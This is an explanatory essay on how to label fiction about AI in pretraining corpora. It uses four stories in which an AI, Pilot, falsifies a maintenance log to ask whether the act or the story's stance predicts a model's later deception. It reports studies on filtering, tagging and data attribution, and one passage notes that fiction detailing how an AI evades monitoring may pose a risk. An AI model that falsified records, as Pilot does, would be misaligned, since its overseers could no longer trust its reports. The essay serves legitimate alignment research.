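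The table lists four views' predictions of how often a model would deceive people after training on each kind of story, compared with a model trained on the ninth set.

| View | Lie endorsed | Lie condemned | Honesty endorsed | Honesty condemned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models copy what AIs do | More | More | Less | Less |
| Models learn what stories approve of | More | Less | Less | More |
| Models copy characters like themselves | More, mainly if Pilot is a hero | More, mainly if Pilot is a hero | Less, mainly if Pilot is a hero | Less, mainly if Pilot is a hero |
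| Models connect an act with its setting | More in similar settings | More in similar settings | Less in similar settings | Less in similar settings |

The condemned stories separate the first two views most clearly. A story that mocks an honest Pilot should still make models more honest if they copy what AIs do, but less honest if they learn what stories approve of.

Real results would probably be a mixture, so it would help to estimate the effects separately. Let *LE* be the rate of deception after stories that endorse the lie, *LC* after stories that condemn it, and *HE* and *HC* the same for honesty, each averaged over heroes and villains. Then:

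$$\text{act effect} = \frac{(LE + LC) - (HE + HC)}{2}$$

$$\text{stance effect} = \frac{(LE + HC) - (LC + HE)}{2}$$

If the four rates were 32, 26, 12 and 16 per cent, in that order, the act effect would be 15 percentage points and the stance effect would be 5. Stance would then matter, but a story that condemned a lie would still leave the model more deceptive than a story about honesty would.

The researchers would need to train several models on each set, because some of the earlier experiments had large chance differences between runs. With five models for each of the eight sets, and a typical variation of 5 points between models trained on the same stories, the stance effect would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 5 points but not one of 2. Pretraining all 40 models from scratch would cost about $1.4 million at the price Tice and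 colleagues paid, so it would make sense to start by further training copies of one existing model.

The tests should measure how the models behave when deception would help them, without relying on what the models say about deception. Some tests should resemble the stories and some should not, because Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only in settings like those in training. The researchers should repeat the tests after ordinary post-training.

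They could also vary where the judgement appears, putting it before the lie, after it, or in a separate training segment. If condemnation reduced a model's deception only when it was in the same segment as the lie, condemnation in a novel's last chapter would do little to offset what the model had learned from a lie in the third chapter.

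## Should a story's stance enter a label meant to track influence?

Until somebody runs that experiment, a researcher who labels stories about AI has to decide what to record without knowing whether stance affects a model. She could label only the act, combine act and stance in one label for "harmful portrayals", record the two separately, or keep every coder's judgement instead of choosing a single one. These are options, not positions that particular people have defended for AI fiction.

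### Label only the act

Coders usually agree more easily on what a fictional AI does than on the story's stance towards it, and researchers have evidence that the act matters but not yet that the stance does. Training also splits a long book into segments, so a coder's judgement of the whole book may have little to do with what the model learned from a passage where the AI lies.

The strongest reply is that two texts can show the same act and have very different effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means but doesn't. Misbehaviour on their tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that made the assistant reason more about its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The best version cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.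 A label that recorded only the act would be the same for both sets, because the assistant behaves well in both.

Those were an assistant's own responses, and an assistant's reasoning isn't the same as a story's stance. Still, the result shows that what surrounds an act can change the act's influence. A researcher who has recorded only acts can't find out whether stance also changes it.

### Use one label for harmful portrayals

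A developer who filters a corpus must either keep or drop each document, so she needs a single answer. A single label takes little effort to assign, and it lets coders weigh details that nobody thought to list in the codebook. Single scores can work well. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated how unsafe web text was on a scale from 0 to 5, and used the ratings to train a small model that was much harder to misuse.

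But a combined label doesn't show why a coder flagged a story. Ana would flag any story in which an AI deceives, and Ben only those that approve of the deception. If their flags didn't predict a model's behaviour, the researcher would have to code the stories again to tell whether the act had no effect, the stance had none, or combining them had masked the effect of one. The word "harmful" also makes coders likelier to guess at a story's influence, which is what she wanted to measure.

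### Record act and stance separately

It is easier to combine separate columns for act and stance later than to split a single column. A researcher could select stories by act today and add a weight for stance once an experiment provides one, much as Hwang regrouped the characters in the television study. The extra work is modest because coders need to judge stance only where the act occurs.

The main objection to including stance is that people who download the labels will probably assume the "stance" column is as reliable as the "act" column, even if coders agreed much less about stance. This is a good reason to publish the agreement figures beside the labels, but a weak reason to leave stance out.

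### Keep the spread of judgements

A single label for the award speech would hide that careful readers disagree about it. A story that some people read as an endorsement and others as a warning might also affect a model differently from one that everybody reads as a warning, but a researcher could test this only if the labels recorded the disagreement.

However, the spread describes readers, who may disagree about a satire because of their politics, and whatever divides them may not affect a model's training. Collecting ten readings of every story would also be very expensive, and a developer would still have to choose a cut-off. She could reduce the cost by collecting ten readings for a sample and one or two for the rest.

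### Alarming text and influential text

Whether stance belongs in the label depends largely on whether it predicts influence. A label is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. A "harmful portrayal" label could accurately record which stories worry readers but poorly predict which stories change a model, so a label meant to track influence has to be checked against measured influence.

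Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) tested how well forecasters could predict a dataset's influence by reading it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 small datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The forecasters then had to say whether a given dataset would noticeably increase a given misbehaviour in a given model.

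Frontier language models that read 100 examples from each dataset were poor at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise. Their AUROC scores were between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour rose than to one where it didn't. On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent.

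A system that had learned from measured outcomes reached 0.80. It used a language model to read the data and rate how coherently and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined those ratings with how often the misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The formula relied mostly on breadth. Reading the data was useful, but only after the researchers had checked which aspect of it mattered, and few coders asked to flag harmful portrayals would think of breadth.

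These results come from datasets of 1,000 chat examples, so they may not carry over to novels in a pretraining corpus. Still, they make it hard to justify a label by pointing out that sensible coders, or capable models, find the flagged text alarming.

### Retraining without the stories

The most direct check is to remove a group of documents, retrain the model and see what changes. For stance, researchers could train one model without the stories that endorse AI deception, another without an equal amount of fiction that condemns it, and a third without an equal amount of fiction on other subjects. If removing the condemning stories reduced deception as much as removing the endorsing ones, stance would deserve no weight in the label. If removing the condemning stories increased deception, developers who relied on a label that records only the act would be deleting useful text.

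The third model matters because removing text can itself change behaviour. When Chen and colleagues deleted a random half of a set of ordinary chats, three of the four models they trained on the rest were worse than under any other treatment, including no filtering.

Doing this for each story separately would be too expensive. But Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and tests, so other researchers could start from those to study groups of stories at lower cost.

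The check should also match what the developer intends to do. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three changes to training data that are easy to confuse. Let θ be the trained model and *f* a measure of its behaviour, here the rate at which it deceives people.

| Change to the data | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|
| Remove document *z* | $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$ |
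| Give the document slightly more weight, $1 + \varepsilon$ | $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Replace the mixture *w* with *w′* | $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$ |

An estimate of one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, a model that has already learned all it can from stories about honest AIs might gain nothing from more of them, even if it would have been worse without the stories it already had. A stance label that predicts the effect of removing stories might therefore not help anyone choose which stories to add.

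### Tracing behaviour back to stories

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual documents contributed to a behaviour, without retraining the model for each one. One common method estimates the second quantity in the table. Researchers could use it to give every story an influence score, then test whether act labels or stance labels predict the scores better.

The scores also need checking. In a study discussed by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a small model back to its training text. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model 21 per cent worse at predicting text, by a standard measure.

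Some documents scored highly merely because they shared common function words with the toxic test prompts or contained a few odd words in an otherwise harmless passage. After Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and suppressed small clusters of tokens instead of whole documents during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

The same could happen with Story 3, which might get a high score because the inquiry and the test questions both use the words "log" and "fault". Finer tracing would help, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that traces undesirable behaviour to particular phrases as well as documents. That method might show whether a story's influence comes from the false entry or from the verdict on it. The paper also notes that existing methods have difficulty with models as large as current ones. *On Representational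 and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim.

Tracing is therefore best for finding candidates for further testing. If stories that condemn AI misbehaviour get low scores under several tracing methods, researchers have a good reason to test them with a training run.

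### The cost of a noisy stance label

Suppose stance does affect influence. Researchers could still miss the effect if coders label stance unreliably, because random errors in a label weaken its correlation with everything else. Statisticians call this attenuation:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of label} \times \text{reliability of outcome}}$$

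Reliability here means the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than error. If stance had a true correlation of 0.30 with influence, the stance label had a reliability of 0.5, and the measure of influence had a reliability of 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they would need about 85 stories if it were 0.30 and about 215 if it were 0.19.

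Noise can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the act has a slightly weaker true correlation than stance, at 0.25, but coders label it with a reliability of 0.9. Its observed correlation is then 0.21, which makes the act look like the better predictor. A researcher who compared only the observed figures would wrongly drop the stance column.

Extra coders help. If the labels of *k* coders each have reliability *r*, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is:

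$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

Averaging the judgements of three coders, each with a reliability of 0.5, raises reliability to 0.75. The observed correlation for stance then rises to 0.23, again higher than the correlation for the act. This is the best practical argument for collecting several judgements, though three language models that make the same mistakes would help less.

Having kappa already calculated is not a good enough reason to put it into the attenuation formula. For a yes-or-no label, kappa matches reliability if both coders say yes equally often and make unrelated mistakes, but neither condition is safe to assume. On the vague question about promoting deception, Ana and Ben's labels had a kappa of 0.29 and a plain correlation of 0.41.

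The formula also assumes that each story has one true stance, which coders record with some error. This is reasonable for Story 3 but doubtful for the award speech. If a text supports two readings, adding coders will give a better estimate of how many readers take each one, but it won't identify a single correct one.

On present evidence, a researcher should record stance in its own column and leave it out of any influence score until someone has measured how much weight it should get. The labels also have uses that don't involve an influence score, and stance matters more for some of these than for others.

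### Counting portrayals

Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, complains that people have told AI models thousands of frightening stories about AI, and that the culture is obsessed with machines turning on us. Checking this requires counting stories, but not knowing their influence. An act label would show how often machines turn on people, but a stance label would be closer to Finn's complaint because it would show how often stories present this as something to fear.

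A fairly accurate label can still give a bad count of something rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 stories endorse AI deception, and a coder correctly labels 95 per cent of those stories and 95 per cent of the rest. She will flag 190 of the 200, but also 490 others by mistake, for a total of 680. Researchers can correct for this if they have estimated the coder's error rates on a carefully checked sample.

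### Removing documents

A developer who deletes every story in which an AI deceives someone will delete a lot of cautionary fiction, because a warning usually has to show what it warns against. The evidence on whether this would be a mistake is mixed. Tice and colleagues' model chose misaligned actions less often after filtering, though their filter also removed much other text. Maini and colleagues got the opposite result when they removed unsafe text of all kinds.

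The table shows how often small models complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics problems, for different versions of the pretraining text. Each of the last three rows adds to the one before.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Unsafe text added, rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
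| Refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think the model that saw only the safest text did worse because it never learned how to respond to anything else. Their rewriting turned a caption for a postcard of a lynching, for instance, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was terrible. A cautionary story can similarly show a harm and make clear what was wrong with it, which is a reason to keep Story 3. The comparison isn't exact, since these models were resisting requests from users, not deciding for themselves whether to deceive anyone.

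Tice and colleagues give a related reason for their filtered model's limited improvement: its training data contained almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. Combining the filter with documents about well-behaved AIs worked about as well as adding those documents alone. Developers who add such documents may therefore gain little from filtering as well.

The filter did little damage to general ability, lowering the average score across seven standard tests from 0.49 to 0.48. Any loss from deleting cautionary fiction would probably be more specific. These stories describe how a deception starts, what harm it does and how people discover it. Story 3 also explains why engineers need an honest maintenance record. A model that had read few such stories might be worse at recognising a deception or explaining what is wrong with it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

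Exempting condemning stories from the filter is a compromise that depends on the least reliable label, stance. According to Transformer, a filter must catch roughly 90 per cent of problematic examples. Every endorsing story that coders mistook for satire would escape the filter and lower the share it catches.

Some stories may also deserve removal even if they condemn the AI's behaviour. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that filtering out discussions of security measures would force AIs to work out how to evade those measures themselves, and make them more likely to slip up. A novel that condemns its AI but explains in detail how it evades monitoring could therefore be a problem. Neither an act label nor a stance label would identify such detail, so a developer worried about it needs a separate label for technical detail.

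### Tagging stories for the model

Developers can also keep a text and mark it, so that the model learns from it without imitating it later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) showed how this could work with very small models of 124 million parameters. An automatic classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned to predict the text that follows each marker. When the team prompted it with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

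Maini and colleagues applied the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages and, as the model generated text, discarded the half of its possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Harmful requests succeeded about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a model given markers only in fine-tuning. Because that second model had standard pretraining, other differences in its training text may explain part of the gap.

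A tag can come from a document's source instead of a coder. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models that saw the source of each document during training and produced less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address. Source tags could help with satire from humour sites. However, *Steerable by Design* (2026) argues that existing tagging methods steer models only within restricted domains because the tags cover too little. If so, a tag for deceptive AIs in fiction might have no effect outside fiction.

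A developer who tagged AI stories would have to decide what "good" means. If she labelled by stance, she would mark Story 3 as good because it rightly condemns the lie. The model would then learn that AIs falsify logs in good text, which is the expectation she wanted to avoid. Labelling by the act is clearly better for this purpose, because it puts the "bad" marker on Pilot's lie in all four stories.

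She should also tag passages rather than whole stories. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked substantially better on individual segments than on entire documents. In Story 3, the false entry could get one marker and the inquiry another. A further marker beside the lie could record the story's stance, so that a training segment containing the lie would include a judgement that might otherwise appear only in the last chapter. This seems worth trying, but there is no evidence yet that it would work.

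A disclaimer in ordinary words probably can't replace a marker. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes the models believe the claim. Markers avoid this problem because the model only has to learn which text goes with which marker, without accepting the marker as a judgement. The developer then supplies the "good" marker when people use the model. But anyone who can supply the "bad" marker may bring the unwanted behaviour back.

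### Choosing stories to add

Stance matters more when a developer is choosing stories to add, because judging them only by what the character does can let in stories she doesn't want. A story that mocks an honest Pilot as a fool would pass, since the Pilot behaves well. She also needs only thousands of stories, not millions, so she can be strict and leave out any that coders disagree about.

Finn argues that removing bad examples isn't enough and that models need stories about robots behaving well, because such stories show how values apply in particular situations. Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they added about 12,000 stories to their other training documents, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI sets a boundary or copes with criticism. Nobody has tested whether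 the stories' approval of good conduct contributed to the drop, so selecting stories for that approval is a sensible precaution but not yet a proven method.

A developer also shouldn't reject every story that involves deception. In the documents that worked so well for Tice and colleagues, an AI often considers a misaligned action and decides against it. If the act label allowed only "yes" and "no", such a story would get the same label as one in which the AI is never tempted, so coders need a third value for an AI that considers the act and refuses.

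### A coding sheet for the Pilot stories

The sheet below records the act separately from the story's stance and from the cues coders use to judge that stance. Coders should fill in one sheet for each act, since a story like *Ex Machina* can treat an escape and an abandonment differently. They list any question they couldn't answer under "cannot tell". Suppose Ruth and Karim have coded all four stories and agree about Stories 3 and 4.

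| | Story 1: Pilot's account | Story 2: award speech | Story 3: collision | Story 4: storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act (does it, considers and refuses, no) | Does it: falsifies the log | Does it: falsifies the log | Does it: falsifies the log | Does it: falsifies the log |
| Actor | Pilot, an AI | Pilot, an AI | Pilot, an AI | Pilot, an AI |
| Role | Hero in its own telling | Prize-winner | Contributes to the wreck, but not cast as a villain | Hero |
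| Outcome | No harm shown | Pilot gets a prize | Two ships collide | The fishing crew get home |
| Explicit comment | Pilot approves | The official approves | The inquiry blames the log | None |
| Stance | Ruth: condemning. Karim: endorsing | Ruth: condemning. Karim: endorsing | Both: condemning | Both: endorsing |
| Cannot tell | How far the radios discredit Pilot | Whom the writer is mocking | Nothing | Nothing |
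| Length of text seen | Whole story | Whole story | Whole story | Whole story |

The next table shows what a researcher looking for influential portrayals of AI deception would flag under each option. The combined label has two rows because coders could take "harmful" in either sense.

| Option | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
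| "Harmful portrayal", meaning any deception | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "Harmful portrayal", meaning approval of deception | Coders split | Coders split | No flag | Flag |
| Act and stance separately | Flag for act, stance unsettled | Flag for act, stance unsettled | Flag for act, condemning | Flag for act, endorsing |
| Spread of judgements | Flag for act, 1 of 2 say endorsing | Flag for act, 1 of 2 say endorsing | Flag for act, 0 of 2 say endorsing | Flag for act, 2 of 2 say endorsing |

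A developer looking for stories to add would take none of the four, because Pilot lies in all of them. How much of the text the coders read makes no difference here, but it would if Ruth and Karim had read Story 3 only as far as the false entry. They could still have recorded the act, but they would have had to write "cannot tell" for the outcome and the stance, and anyone using their labels would need to know that Ruth and Karim never saw the page with the collision.
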